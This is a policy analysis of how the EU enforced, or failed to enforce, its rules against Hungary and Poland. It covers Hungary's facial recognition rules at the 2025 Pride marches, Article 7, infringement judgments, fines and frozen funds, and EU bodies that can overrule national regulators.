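In May 2025, the police allowed several small demonstrations, most of them for LGBTQ rights, and then banned a larger one with the same agenda. The Kúria, Hungary's supreme court, overturned that ban, but too late for the organisers to hold the event safely. They changed the date, the police banned the event again, and the Kúria eventually upheld the new ban. Amnesty International's *The State of the World's Human Rights* reports that the court upheld every ban that organisers challenged, which overlooks the Kúria's first ruling.

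Budapest's mayor, Gergely Karácsony, tried to avoid the Assembly Act by making Pride a municipal event. The police banned it anyway. According to Liberties, a European civil liberties group, Karácsony replied that they "could have used the same force to ban unicorns". The march took place on 28 June without police interference. ECNL puts the crowd at 200,000 to 300,000, while the organisers estimated 350,000 to 400,000. The authorities said they would not open infraction proceedings against participants.

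The Pride march in Pécs, a city in southern Hungary, had less protection. Police banned it in September, the Kúria upheld the ban, and the organiser held the march anyway on 4 October. It too drew a record crowd, and the police didn't intervene.

Observers spotted facial recognition vans at both marches, according to ECNL. The sightings suggest that the police were prepared to identify people, but they don't show that anyone searched the register. The police also wouldn't need a van to identify someone, because the system accepts a still from any camera.

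The turnout suggests that the threat of identification didn't keep most supporters away, although nobody can count those who stayed home because they feared, for example, losing their jobs. When the police threaten fines but never impose them, the courts also have little to review, because participants have no fine to appeal.

Prosecutors did charge the organisers, Karácsony in January 2026 and the Pécs organiser in February, according to reports cited in Magyar Helsinki Bizottság's *A gyülekezési joggal kapcsolatos jogszabály-módosítási javaslatok* (2026), a joint paper by Hungarian rights groups. By 4 June prosecutors had dropped the charges. Mandiner's *Karácsony Gergely fellélegezhet, az NGO-k ünnepelnek* (2026), a report in a conservative news outlet, linked this to an EU court judgment in April against the 2021 child protection law, but the change of government may have mattered just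 as much.

### What the enforcers did

Over 40 organisations signed an open letter asking the Commission to investigate the facial recognition rules. The civil-society lawyers also asked the AI Office to find out from Hungary how the police obtained a direct connection to the system, how long that took and what part the forensic institute's experts played. The request was sensible because the answer could have shown whether the police could identify people on the spot, but the Office had no power to compel a police force to reply.

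In June 2025, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen publicly called on Hungary to let Budapest Pride go ahead, a political appeal with no legal effect. On 30 September, four days before the Pécs march, ECNL, Liberties and HCLU asked the Commission for an expedited infringement procedure (ECNL, *Civil society urges the European Commission to uphold the AI Act*, 2025). They also asked it to request interim measures once the case reached court, to stop Hungary from using the laws before a judgment.

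Four days was far too short, since the Commission must first exchange formal letters with the government. But 200 days had passed since parliament adopted the law. In 2012, when Hungary removed its data protection commissioner, the Commission sent its first letter within three weeks. In a review published after the 2026 change of government, ECNL wrote that the use of facial recognition in Hungary "remains unchallenged", and no infringement procedure over it had become public.

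Members of the European Parliament could protest but couldn't open a case themselves. Biometric Update's *Hungary to use FRT for LGBTQ surveillance* reports that in April 2025 Brando Benifei, who had helped lead the Parliament's work on the AI Act, called the planned use of facial recognition a clear breach of the Act.

The Hungarian data protection authority, NAIH, was in a better position than anyone in Brussels to establish the facts. EU law on police data already allowed biometric searches only where strictly necessary, and NAIH could have inspected the system without waiting for the AI Act. HCLU complained to NAIH in July 2025, but about the authorities' refusal to release information, a narrower issue than whether the searches were lawful. The three groups' submission of 7 November mentions no decision on that complaint. Hungary's designated AI authority, a government minister, could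 not lawfully supervise police AI.

The Hungarian courts had little time, and they could rule on the bans on assemblies without deciding whether facial recognition was lawful. Hegyi (2026) explains in *A tiltakozás alapjog!* that an organiser has three days to find a lawyer and challenge a ban. The Kúria is both the first and the last court to hear the case, and an organiser who loses may have to pay for the police's lawyer. By July 2025, the Kúria's rulings allowed the police to ban an assembly because a speaker was known to be LGBTQ.

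### Are the rules still in force?

In 2026 the Budapest police accepted notice of the Pride march, which they had banned a year earlier, although the Assembly Act had not changed. Hegyi, a legal expert at HCLU, told a newspaper he suspected that Orbán had ordered the 2025 ban and that the change of government explained the new decision (Czene, 2026, *A rendőrség feltehetőleg a kormányváltás miatt nem tiltotta meg a Budapest Pride-ot*). Another possible explanation is the April judgment, which had removed much of the ban's legal basis. The Kúria was still ruling against organisers in March.

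The new prime minister, Péter Magyar, thought the police could have allowed the 2025 march under the existing rules. On 9 June he told RTL that his government would amend the law if professional bodies or civil groups thought it necessary (*A Pride-törvény módosítását és az azonos neműek házasságát is megvitatná a kormány*, 2026). Nine days later, six groups asked for the ban to be repealed and the earlier limits on facial recognition restored, followed by a public debate on which offences justify its use (HVG, *Civil szervezetek kérik a kormánytól és a parlamenttől a Pride megtartását ellehetetlenítő*, 2026). Hegyi proposed a stricter limit for demonstrations, where the police could use facial recognition only to identify people who had committed violence.

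On 13 October, parliament voted by 139 to 51 to rewrite the 2021 child protection law. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Hungary cuts anti-LGBT legislation* (2026), the new text drops the ban on portraying or promoting sexual and gender diversity and instead protects minors from material that could "seriously impair" their development. Euronews' *Elfogadta a parlament az új gyermekvédelmi törvényt* (2026) reported that the Commission welcomed the change.

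This probably weakened the ban on Pride even if nobody amended the Assembly Act. Section 13/A takes its content from the child protection law, so changing that law changes which assemblies the police must ban. Facial recognition doesn't depend on that law, because the 2025 amendment covers every infraction. It would still cover a protester who blocks a tram line or a marcher who strays beyond the notified route.

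The facial recognition rules were still in force in June 2026. *Elfogadták az új gyermekvédelmi törvényt* (Benics, 2026) and *Elfogadta a magyar parlament az új gyermekvédelmi törvényt* (Vajdaság MA, 2026) describe the October package and mention no change to the rules, so they were probably still in force in December, seven months after Magyar took office with enough votes to repeal them. The most recent challenge came from the opposition party KDNP, which asked the Constitutional Court on 27 November to annul parts of the amended child protection law (Bábel, 2026, *A KDNP 15 pontban kéri a gyermekvédelmi törvény egyes részeinek megsemmisítését*).

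Magyar's government may have had more urgent work. But any government can benefit from being able to identify protesters, and the next government will also have this power if it remains in law.

### The rules, the dates or the Commission

The AI Act's phased start explains only a small part of the failure to enforce it. Article 5 was already in force when Hungary passed its law, but member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities and set penalties. No national body could enforce the ban under the Act at the Budapest march in June, but the deadline had passed by the Pécs march in October. The Commission could have started an infringement procedure at any time after Hungary's law took effect, because that procedure doesn't require a national AI authority.

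The rules themselves left a larger gap. Whether Hungary broke Article 5 depends on how quickly the system identified people, which server logs would show. No EU body could get those logs quickly without Hungarian cooperation, and the authorities faced no penalty for refusing to answer questions. A duty to submit such laws for approval before they take effect would have required the government to explain how the system worked before using it.

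The Commission's choices also mattered. It had reasons to be cautious about bringing a case over facial recognition, but it could still have formally asked Hungary how the system worked, which would have taken little effort even if the government had refused to answer. The definition was untested and the facts were uncertain, and a weak first case could have led to a ruling that narrowed the AI Act's ban for the whole EU. The Commission was also already suing Hungary over the 2021 child protection law, and in June 2025 an Advocate General had advised the Court to rule against Hungary. Waiting for that judgment was a reasonable way to attack the ban on Pride, but it came in April 2026, nearly ten months after the Budapest march, and didn't cover facial recognition.

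Political protection seems unlikely to explain this caution, because Fidesz had left the European People's Party four years earlier and the Commission was fighting Orbán's government in court on a closely related matter. Legal uncertainty or a lack of time fits better, though we can't tell which from one case. We also can't tell how the Commission would respond to a proven breach, since nobody has established that the police identified any marcher in real time.

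The change of government makes the question easier to investigate. Magyar's ministers could release the 2025 logs without admitting any wrongdoing of their own, and the Commission could ask for them without a confrontation. If neither happens while the facial recognition rules remain in force, Orbán's resistance will no longer be enough to explain the inaction.

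## The record of court judgments, fines and frozen funds

If the Commission ever takes up Hungary's facial recognition rules, it will have to use general tools that predate the AI Act. It has already used them against Hungary and Poland in disputes over courts, asylum, universities and the media, so we have a decade of results to judge them by.

### Article 7

Article 7 of the EU Treaty is the only procedure that can take away a member state's vote. Four-fifths of the other governments can first declare a clear risk of a serious breach of EU values. The heads of government can then find that a serious and persistent breach exists, but only if all of them except the accused state's leader agree. After that, a qualified majority can suspend the state's voting rights.

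The Commission started the procedure against Poland in December 2017, and the European Parliament started it against Hungary in September 2018. Ministers held hearings for years but never voted on the opening declaration, which no single country could have blocked. Hungary and Poland protected each other from the later stage, which required a unanimous vote. After PiS left office, Slovakia's prime minister, Robert Fico, promised to protect Orbán. Because a veto was certain at that stage, many ministers probably saw little point in quarrelling with a colleague over a declaration that carried no penalty.

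The Commission withdrew the Polish case in May 2024, after PiS had lost power. The Hungarian case is still open. Magyar's ministers reported on their reforms in May and June 2026, but the other governments did not close the case, according to Wahl. The European People's Party (EPP) Group, which includes Magyar's Tisza party, argues in *End Article 7 proceedings against Hungary* that the country no longer breaches EU values. In September, members of the European Parliament seemed ready to agree, Euronews reported in *MEPs on track to end article 7 against Hungary* (2026). By December, the Socialists were demanding more reforms first, and the question had become tied to negotiations over the Parliament's mid-term reshuffle, according to Euronews' *Socialists put brakes on Hungary's bid to end EU rule-of-law scrutiny* (2026).

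Kelemen's theory that party groups protect their members fits this rather well, although the government they now protect is undoing Orbán's system. In eight years, Article 7 has caused Hungary some embarrassment, but Hungary has not lost any voting rights or money under it.

### Judgments that arrive after the damage

The Commission can open an infringement procedure whenever it chooses, without the consent of other governments, though it now does this much less often than it once did. It sends the state two formal warnings and sues if the state doesn't comply.

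The table shows how long seven prominent cases took, counting from the law or decision at issue to the first judgment on it.

| Case | Start of breach | Judgment | Delay | Position by the time of the judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary, early retirement of judges (C-286/12) | January 2012 | November 2012 | 10 months | Successors held many of the senior posts |
| Poland, early retirement of Supreme Court judges (C-619/18) | April 2018 | June 2019 | 15 months | Judges already back at work after an interim order |
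| Poland, discipline of judges (C-204/21) | February 2020 | June 2023 | 40 months | Poland had replaced the disciplinary chamber |
| Hungary, Central European University (C-66/18) | April 2017 | October 2020 | 42 months | University had moved most teaching to Vienna |
| Hungary, child protection law (C-769/22) | June 2021 | April 2026 | 58 months | Fidesz had just lost the election |
| Hungary, Klubrádió's licence (C-92/23) | February 2021 | February 2026 | 60 months | Station had been online-only for five years |
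| Hungary, asylum rules (C-808/18) | September 2015 | December 2020 | 63 months | Most of the rules still in force |

The median case took 42 months, and a parliamentary term is usually 48. These are well-known cases rather than a random sample, and simpler ones may go faster. The case over Hungary's data protection commissioner took 27 months. But disputes over a captured AI regulator would probably be well known too, so they may take about as long as the cases here.

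The Klubrádió case, which involved an independent radio station critical of Orbán, is the closest parallel to AI enforcement because a regulator made the decision. The media authority refused to renew the station's licence over lapses in its paperwork. The Court held that automatic refusal was disproportionate for minor breaches that the station had since corrected, as Wahl explains. A state is therefore responsible for what its regulator does, and could be taken to court if its AI authority harassed a newspaper. A regulator that does nothing is harder to challenge because there is no decision to review, so the Commission usually has to prove a consistent pattern of inaction.

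The dates in *Hungary's anti-LGBTI law and EU values* (De Groot, 2026) suggest that the Court caused more of the delay over the child protection law than the Commission did. The Commission opened its procedure a month after parliament adopted the law, decided to sue a year later and filed the case five months after that, 18 months in total. The Court then took another 40 months. It can hear urgent cases faster, as it did with both groups of retired judges, but even a fast judgment may restore little. Hungary let its judges return or take compensation, and few of them recovered the senior posts they had held.

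A government can also comply with a judgment and then do something similar under another name. In June 2020 the Court ruled against a Hungarian law that made foreign-funded civil groups register and label themselves. Hungary repealed the law in 2021. In December 2023 it created the Sovereignty Protection Office, which could investigate many of the same groups.

### Interim orders and daily fines

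The Court can order a state to suspend a law while a case is running. Its best result came in Poland in 2018, when PiS lowered the retirement age of Supreme Court judges from 70 to 65 and so removed more than a third of them. The Commission sued on 2 October. Seventeen days later the Court's vice-president ordered Poland to let the judges return, and by the new year Poland had changed the law without the Court having imposed a fine.

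That order was easy to obey and to check, since everyone could see whether the judges had returned to work. PiS had other ways to put pressure on judges, including the Supreme Court's new disciplinary chamber, which could suspend judges and lift their immunity from prosecution. A judicial council that PiS had remade chose the chamber's members.

Case C-204/21 partly concerned the chamber. In July 2021 the vice-president of the Court ordered Poland to suspend the chamber's work on judges' immunity and to stop applying other parts of a 2019 law on judicial discipline. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal, which PiS had packed, declared the same day that such orders didn't bind Poland. In October the vice-president imposed a penalty of €1 million a day. He halved the penalty in April 2023 because Poland had partly complied, and it ended with the judgment that June.

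The total came to about €550 million. PiS refused to pay, so the Commission deducted the money from EU payments to Poland. Poland argued that it owed nothing for the period after July 2022, when a law replaced the chamber with a new one. In February 2025 the EU's General Court rejected that argument and upheld deductions of about €320 million.

The withheld recovery money seems to have mattered more than the fine in ending Poland's disciplinary chamber, though both pushed in the same direction. The fine cost Poland about €365 million a year. Over the same months, the Commission was withholding a recovery plan worth €35 billion and had made the end of the chamber a condition of payment. PiS passed the replacement law within days of the Commission approving the plan. In early 2023 the party pushed through a further law on judicial discipline, again to unlock the recovery money. President Andrzej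 Duda, a PiS ally, sent that law to the Constitutional Tribunal, where feuding judges couldn't assemble a quorum.

Hungary's asylum case is a cleaner test of fines, and they worked poorly. The Court ruled in December 2020 that Hungary was unlawfully denying people access to asylum. Hungary kept most of the system, so the Commission sued again. In June 2024 the Court imposed a lump sum of €200 million, plus €1 million for each further day of non-compliance (C-123/22). Orbán called the ruling outrageous and didn't comply, and the Commission again deducted the money. If the penalty ran every day until the election of April 2026, the total reached about €870 million. A hard line on migration was popular with Orbán's voters, and the fine gave him something to campaign against.

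The EU can deduct these penalties from its payments to the government without the government's consent. That is an advantage, but it doesn't guarantee that the government will change its behaviour.

A case under the AI Act would also take a long time to result in a fine. The Court of Justice of the European Union can fine a state in a first judgment only if the state hasn't reported how it put a directive into national law (*Judgment of the Court in Case C-769/22*, 2026). The AI Act is a regulation, which applies directly, so the Commission would need to win a first case and then sue again if the state ignored the judgment. In the asylum dispute, the two judgments were 42 months apart.

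Interim orders avoid that wait. Within weeks of the Commission's application, the Court could order a police force to switch off a facial recognition system. Checking compliance would be much harder than counting judges, because the police hold the system's logs.

### A breach of the EU's founding values

Article 2 of the EU Treaty lists the values on which the Union rests, including human dignity, democracy, equality and the rule of law. Until 21 April 2026, the Court had used it only alongside more specific rules. On that date, in C-769/22, it found that the Hungarian child protection law later used as the basis for banning Pride breached Article 2 as a separate ground.

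The Court first found that restricting the portrayal of homosexuality and gender change in media, advertising and other services broke EU rules on the free movement of services. States may restrict services to protect children, but not on the premise that any portrayal of gay or transgender people is harmful. The Court then found serious breaches of several fundamental rights, including, for the first time, the right to human dignity. Finally, it treated the measures as a coordinated series that stigmatised a whole group and, through the law's title, associated its members with convicted paedophiles.

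Only "manifest and particularly serious breaches" of the Article 2 values count. Breaching several fundamental rights may indicate such a breach but isn't enough to establish one. *Making Article 2 TEU Justiciable* (Río Santos, 2026) identifies three features that made the Hungarian law's breach serious enough: a discriminatory premise repeated across four sectors, the lack of any scientific basis for that premise, and the slur in the law's title. Nobody yet knows how many of these features a future case would need.

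Hungary objected that the Court was taking a power the treaties had given to governments. On this view, Article 7 is the route for breaches of values, and its high majorities are meant to stop the EU from judging a country's constitution or its family and education policies too readily. The objection has some force, because governments wrote a political procedure, it stalled, and the Court then enforced the same values through infringement actions. The Court replied that Article 7 and infringement actions have different aims and consequences, so one doesn't exclude the other. It added that a state can't accept the values in order to join and then disregard them. Sixteen member states had supported the Commission, which weakens the suggestion that the Court imposed this reading on unwilling governments.

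In *The Autonomous Role of Article 2 TEU*, published by the Swedish research institute SIEPS, former Court judge Lucia Serena Rossi defends the high threshold because it limits the EU's reach into national affairs. She is less comfortable with how the Court brought the case within EU law. It reasoned that some people covered by the Hungarian rules might offer their services online, a test that almost any national rule on education could meet. The competence objection therefore looks stronger against the services part of the judgment than against the part on values. Like Orbán's appeal to sovereignty, that objection would have little force against the AI Act.

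### Could the capture of an AI regulator qualify?

Rossi suggests three conditions for using Article 2 alone: a clear regression in protecting EU values, violations on a significant scale, and a significant impact on society. An interior minister's pressure on the head of one authority would probably not meet the second condition. The Commission could still sue under the AI Act's rules on independence, which are more specific and have no such threshold.

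The word "manifest" is an even bigger obstacle. Hungary wrote its discrimination into a published statute, so the Court could rely largely on the text. Quiet methods such as hollowing out leave no such text.

A coordinated set of measures might breach Article 2. For example, a government could move oversight of police AI from the data protection authority to a minister, let the police use facial recognition at protests, abolish appeals against the resulting fines and apply all this mainly to opposition rallies. Each step would be public, and together they would attack democracy and the rule of law across a whole society. De Groot considers that, given the judgment, Hungary's ban on Pride would itself breach Article 2. The facial recognition rules passed in the same bill could strengthen such a case, but a case based on those rules alone would be much harder to win.

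Winning on Article 2 also wouldn't stop the software any sooner. The state would have the same duty to comply, and the Commission would still have to sue again for a fine, although the Court might set a larger one.

A less famous part of the judgment may be more useful. Hungary had widened access to the criminal records of people convicted of sexual offences against children. The Court found a breach of data protection law because the rules didn't define precisely enough who could see the records and under what conditions. The Court didn't need evidence that anybody had misused them. The EU's directive on police data also requires safeguards for facial recognition, so the Commission could perhaps challenge the text of Hungary's 2025 rules without first obtaining the police logs. The case would concern inadequate safeguards rather than the AI Act's ban, but it looks considerably easier to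 prove.

### Strasbourg on surveillance

All EU members accept the judgments of the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which is not an EU body. The court hears complaints from individuals, so cases don't depend on the Commission's willingness to sue. Many surveillance cases fail because the people who bring them can't prove they were watched. Since *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), people at risk from a secret surveillance law can often challenge the law itself in Strasbourg without that proof, if their own country offers no effective remedy.

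In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the Court ruled directly on facial recognition. Moscow police traced a man who had ridden the metro with a life-size cardboard figure of an activist, and the Russian courts fined him. He couldn't prove that the police had used facial recognition, because Russian law didn't require them to record its use. The Court accepted that they had used it, since they found him within days and the government offered no other explanation. It held that using such intrusive technology against a peaceful protester violated his rights. A Hungarian marcher whom the police identified could use the same reasoning if the state kept its facial recognition logs secret.

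The ruling changed nothing in Russia, which had already left the Council of Europe, the court's parent body. Compliance depends on pressure from other governments, and the court can't impose daily fines. Britain tightened its protection of journalists' material after losing a 2021 case on mass interception. Hungary lost *Szabó and Vissy* in January 2016 and a similar case in 2022, but the European Commission's *Country Chapter on the rule of law situation in Hungary* (2026), published in July, still lists the lack of safeguards and effective oversight for secret surveillance as a concern.

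### Frozen funds

The EU can withhold money under several laws with different conditions, so published totals of frozen funds rarely match. The conditionality regulation, in force since January 2021, covers breaches of the rule of law that affect the EU budget sufficiently directly. The rules for cohesion funds, which support poorer regions, also require, among other things, that states respect fundamental rights when they use the money. The recovery fund, set up after the pandemic, pays when a state completes the reforms in its agreed plan.

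| Money | Main concern | Amount | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary, conditionality regulation | Corruption and public procurement | €6.3bn frozen in December 2022 | €4.2bn released in October 2026 |
| Hungary, cohesion funds | Independence of the courts | About €10.2bn | Released in December 2023 |
| Hungary, recovery fund | Courts and corruption | About €10.4bn | Still under review in October 2026 |
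| Poland, recovery and cohesion funds | Independence of the courts | Up to €137bn | Commission cleared the way in February 2024 |

Even the conditionality regulation started slowly. Hungary and Poland challenged it, and the heads of government agreed that the Commission should wait for the Court's ruling. The Court upheld the regulation in February 2022, and the Commission opened its case against Hungary that April, after Fidesz had won re-election. In December, governments froze 55% of the funds committed to three Hungarian programmes. They decided by qualified majority, so Hungary couldn't veto the freeze. The amount frozen was more than seven times Hungary's asylum penalties up to the 2026 election.

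EU budget rules cancel commitments that stay frozen for about two years, and Hungary permanently lost roughly €1 billion this way at the end of 2024. A similar loss a year later would explain why the EU froze €6.3 billion but had only €4.2 billion left to release. An expiry date is useful because the government loses money by waiting. However, the measures can also harm people who aren't responsible for the government's conduct. They barred universities run by Hungary's public interest trusts from new EU student exchange and research grants, and according to Xinhua's *Hungary regains access to 4.2 bln euros in EU funds* (2026), those programmes may not resume until spring 2027.

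Under Orbán, Hungary made reforms in return for EU money, but their quality was uneven. It set up an Integrity Authority to watch over EU spending, but new legislation in June 2026 still had to remove obstacles to the authority's work. A 2023 reform gave more power to the National Judicial Council, which judges elect. According to the European Commission, the council used that power in 2025 to block transfers of judges. It also rejected decisions by the head of the courts' administration to annul the competitions for two judicial posts. In early 2026 it challenged an emergency decree that told courts to drop certain cases, and the Constitutional Court annulled the relevant parts that May. The reform therefore had some practical effect, but court presidents investigated judges who had been the target of smear campaigns, and the share of Hungarians who considered their courts independent fell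 from 43% in 2022 to 31% in 2026.

The conditionality regulation is of limited use for AI oversight because it covers only breaches that affect the EU budget or seriously risk doing so. It could probably apply if a government captured the body that checks software used to award EU-funded contracts, because EU money would be at risk. But facial recognition at a march has no obvious effect on the budget. The cohesion rules on fundamental rights cover more abuses, but the Commission would still have to connect the abuse to how the state uses the funds.

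### Did the frozen money help to defeat Orbán?

Supporters of conditionality can point out that Fidesz won easily in 2022, before the main freeze, and lost badly in 2026, after more than three years of it. By then about €16 billion was blocked, roughly 8% of Hungary's annual output. Magyar promised to get the money released, which even voters with no interest in judicial councils could understand. PiS also lost in 2023 while Poland's recovery money was blocked, and the Polish opposition had made much the same promise.

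The domestic explanation does not depend on anything Brussels did. Inflation in Hungary passed 25% in early 2023, and growth was weak for years afterwards. In February 2024 the president resigned over a pardon for a man who had helped cover up child abuse, and the scandal turned Magyar, then a little-known Fidesz insider, into a national figure. Fidesz had never faced an opponent who could unite most of the opposition vote behind a single party. *Breaking the Spell* credits the local organising that followed.

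Domestic causes could probably have been enough on their own, and the freeze probably made them a little worse. Spread over the EU's seven-year budget, €16 billion is about 1% of Hungary's annual output, which is noticeable but much smaller than the inflation shock. Two lost elections are too few to separate these effects, especially as voters in many countries removed governments after the inflation of 2022. Comparing Hungarian towns that relied heavily on EU projects with similar towns that didn't would give better evidence. If the freeze mattered, Fidesz should have lost more support in the towns that relied on them.

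There is stronger evidence that the money shaped what Magyar did after he won. His government amended over 100 pieces of legislation within months, according to Xinhua. Several of the amendments matched the Commission's demands on procurement, asset declarations and the Integrity Authority. Hungary also joined the European Public Prosecutor's Office, which Orbán had refused to do. By mid-July the government had made no progress on lobbying rules or the fair distribution of state advertising. There is also no sign that money depended on the facial recognition rules, which parliament apparently did not change.

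The pattern has exceptions. The new government also let the "state of danger" lapse and abolished the Sovereignty Protection Office, neither of which was among the four areas the Commission cited when it proposed lifting the freeze. Two months is also a short time to judge what a government has neglected. Still, making some funding conditional on AI oversight might be a good way to get a new government to repair it early.

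### Releasing the money too soon

The Commission has twice faced strong criticism for paying out too early, once with Orbán in power and once after PiS had lost.

On 13 December 2023 the Commission adopted an unpublished decision that released about €10.2 billion to Hungary, citing the country's judicial reform. EU leaders met the next day to decide whether to open membership talks with Ukraine, which Orbán had threatened to veto. He left the room and let the others agree to open them. *EU Advocate General* (Freund, 2026), by Daniel Freund, a Green member of the European Parliament and a long-standing critic of Orbán, describes the Parliament's suspicion that the money was released in exchange for Orbán not using his veto. The Commission maintained that Hungary had met the conditions. The timing suggests a trade, but the reform was also real, so the timing doesn't settle the Commission's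 motive.

The Parliament sued in Case C-225/24, and in February 2026 Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta advised the Court to annul the decision. She considers that the Commission may not pay until the required reforms are in force and effectively applied, and that it must show that the state has met each condition (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-225/24*, 2026). Her opinion doesn't bind the Court. eucrim's *Case C-225/24* lists the application and the opinion but no judgment, so the challenge has produced no ruling in over two years. If the Court annuls the decision, Magyar's government will have to repay any money owed.

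Ćapeta's standard would matter a good deal for regulators because a government would have to let an AI authority do its work before receiving the money. A government can quickly pass a law guaranteeing the authority's independence, but whether the authority will investigate a ministry becomes clear only after a complaint or two.

The Commission cleared the way for Poland to receive up to €137 billion in February 2024, two months after Donald Tusk's government replaced that of PiS. Tusk had an action plan and had made some changes by ministerial order, but most of the legislation to repair the courts didn't exist yet. John Morijn and Kim Lane Scheppele warned in May 2026 that the Commission had moved too fast and shouldn't repeat the mistake in Hungary, as Wahl reports. They argued that it should release money only when laws have been enacted and the authorities apply them.

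The Commission had a reasonable case for releasing Poland's money. President Duda could veto Tusk's laws, so strict conditions would have punished a reforming government for something it couldn't control, and the recovery money had a deadline. But the release also gave up the Commission's leverage over Duda and PiS, not only over Tusk. Duda's successor, Karol Nawrocki, won the 2025 election with PiS's support, and much of the judicial system that PiS built is still in place after the freeze ended.

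Magyar has a two-thirds majority, so he does not have that excuse. On 23 September 2026 the Commission proposed releasing the €4.2 billion after concluding that Hungary had dealt with the problems in procurement, corruption controls, conflicts of interest and prosecution (Xinhua's *EU Commission proposes unlocking 4.2 billion euros in frozen funds for Hungary* (2026)). Governments approved the release within three weeks, compared with the roughly three months they took to approve the freeze in 2022.

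Two months before that proposal, the Commission had reported that the new anti-corruption measures hadn't yet come into effect and that Hungary had made no progress on prosecuting high-level corruption. According to Freund (2026) in *Ungarn erfüllt Bedingungen für Freigabe von EU-Milliarden*, members of the European Parliament who visited Budapest found the conditions largely met but said it remained to be seen whether the laws would work in practice. The release looks early by the standard Ćapeta proposed for the cohesion rules. Hungary's entry into the European Public Prosecutor's Office makes the release easier to defend than Poland's, because prosecutors outside the government's control can now pursue fraud involving EU money even if Magyar's reforms fall short. No comparable body could step in if a Hungarian AI authority stopped investigating the police.

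## Regulators that an EU body can overrule, replace or protect

Fines and frozen funds pressure a government but leave it to decide whether to give way. The EU can act more directly in a few fields, including competition, data protection, banking and fraud, through powers to change a national regulator's decision, take over its work or keep the regulator's head in office. It has these powers mostly because a weak regulator in these fields can cost people in other countries money. National regulators sit on many of the bodies that use the powers, so a power can fail because the offending government blocks it or because other regulators are reluctant to use it against a colleague.

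### Keeping a case away from a national authority

The Commission and the national competition authorities both enforce the EU's rules against cartels and abuse of market power. If the Commission opens its own proceedings, the national authorities lose the power to apply those rules to the same conduct. The Commission must consult an authority that is already working on the case, but it doesn't need that authority's agreement. The Commission can therefore fully replace a national authority on a case, but getting it to do so is difficult because the EU courts let it reject complaints that it doesn't consider a priority.

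In November 2016 Sped-Pro, a Polish freight company, complained to the Commission that PKP Cargo, a rail company controlled by the Polish state, had abused its dominant position by refusing it a long-term contract on market terms. The Commission rejected the complaint in August 2019, saying that the Polish competition authority knew the market and was better placed to investigate. Sped-Pro objected that neither this authority nor the Polish courts were independent of the government.

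The EU's General Court annulled the Commission's rejection of the complaint in February 2022. The court had not previously considered how rule-of-law defects affect the choice between the Commission and a national competition authority, according to *The General Court annuls the decision of the Commission rejecting a complaint* (General Court of the European Union, 2022). It approved a two-step test from cases on European arrest warrants, under which one member state hands over a suspect to another. The first step is to determine whether the country's courts generally lack independence, creating a real risk of an unfair trial. The second is to determine whether the person concerned faces that risk.

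In *Sped-Pro*, Cseres and Hwija (2023) point out, the Commission took no position on the first step and declared that Sped-Pro had failed the second. Yet Sped-Pro had supplied specific evidence. It said that the Polish authority had been lenient towards PKP Cargo and that the prosecutor general had challenged the authority's decisions about the company. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Mutual Trust and Rule-of-Law Considerations in EU Competition Law*, it also argued that the prime minister could remove the authority's head at any time. The Court held only that the Commission had to examine the evidence properly before sending Sped-Pro back to the Polish authority, and did not decide whether any of it proved capture.

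The Commission can therefore still reject such a complaint if it gives better reasons, and it seems to have done so. Sped-Pro sued again in February 2026, according to MLex's *Sped-Pro's pleas against rejected antitrust complaint published by EU court* (2026). It now argues that the length of the procedure affected the outcome and could make it too late for Sped-Pro to claim damages. It lost a similar argument in 2022 because it hadn't shown that the delay harmed its defence. More than nine years after the complaint, the Commission had still not ruled on whether PKP Cargo broke the law.

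The judgment may also help less when a regulator has been deprived of resources than when it is under political control. In the earlier *Si.mobil* case (2014), the General Court refused to make the Commission check whether a national authority had the institutional, financial and technical means to do its job. Cseres and Hwija think the newer judgment updates that position. But *Si.mobil*, unlike the newer case, concerned a complaint that a national authority was already handling. A captured authority could perhaps exploit that difference by opening a file and leaving it open.

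The Commission routinely leaves cases to national authorities that have already started work on them. In November 2025 it rejected a complaint against Latvia's state-owned rail manager because the Latvian authority was dealing with the dispute (Cooper, 2025, *Latvian rail-cargo company's EU antitrust complaint rejected*). Nothing suggests that Latvia's authority is captured. But the case is similar enough to the Polish one to show how easily a complaint about a state company ends up with that state's own regulator.

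An EU directive required Poland to guarantee the independence of its competition authority by February 2021, but two years later Poland still hadn't put the directive into national law. The AI Act is a regulation, so a government can't postpone its independence rules in this way.

### Overruling a national regulator

The European Data Protection Board can overrule a national data protection authority. Its members are the heads of those authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor. When a company handles personal data across several countries, the authority in the country of its main EU base leads the investigation and sends a draft decision to the others. If another authority objects and the lead authority won't change the draft, the Board decides the disputed points.

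The Board needs a two-thirds majority and has one month to decide, which it can extend by another. If it can't reach that majority, it has two more weeks to decide by simple majority. The lead authority must then issue a final decision that follows the Board's, and neither the authority nor its government can veto the Board's decision.

The Board has used this power mostly against the Irish authority, because many large technology companies have their EU base in Ireland. In 2022 the Irish authority proposed to stop Meta from sending European Facebook users' data to the United States but saw no need for a fine. Other authorities disagreed, and in 2023 the Board made it impose one, which came to €1.2 billion, then the largest under EU data protection law.

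Critics had long accused the Irish authority of being too gentle with companies that matter to Ireland's economy. The authority rejected the charge and pointed to the number and complexity of its cases. The Board didn't have to settle that argument, because it can act on a wrong decision whatever the reason for the error. This is an advantage when capture is hard to prove, for example because the pressure came in an unrecorded phone call.

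The Board can also order an authority to investigate further. It did so in three Meta cases in 2022, and the Irish authority sued, arguing that the Board had exceeded its powers. The General Court dismissed those claims in January 2025. Such an order would be useful against a regulator that shields someone by keeping its investigation narrow.

Other regulators cannot object until the responsible regulator produces a draft, which is why the Board also has an urgency procedure. In exceptional circumstances, any affected authority can impose measures in its own territory for up to three months and ask the Board for an urgent binding decision. An authority can also request one if the responsible regulator has failed to act. The Board must decide within two weeks, by simple majority.

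The process took less than four months when Norway, which applies EU data protection law without being a member state, acted against Meta. In July 2023 its authority temporarily banned Meta from relying on certain legal grounds to target advertising using Norwegians' behaviour on Facebook and Instagram. It then asked the Board for a permanent ban in all the countries that apply the law. The Board agreed on 27 October and gave Ireland two weeks to impose the ban, which Ireland did on 10 November. The underlying complaints against Meta, however, dated from 2018.

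The Board can refuse to act urgently. In 2021 the Hamburg authority asked for a similar order over the sharing of WhatsApp users' data with Facebook, but the Board found the case for urgency too weak and asked Ireland to investigate instead.

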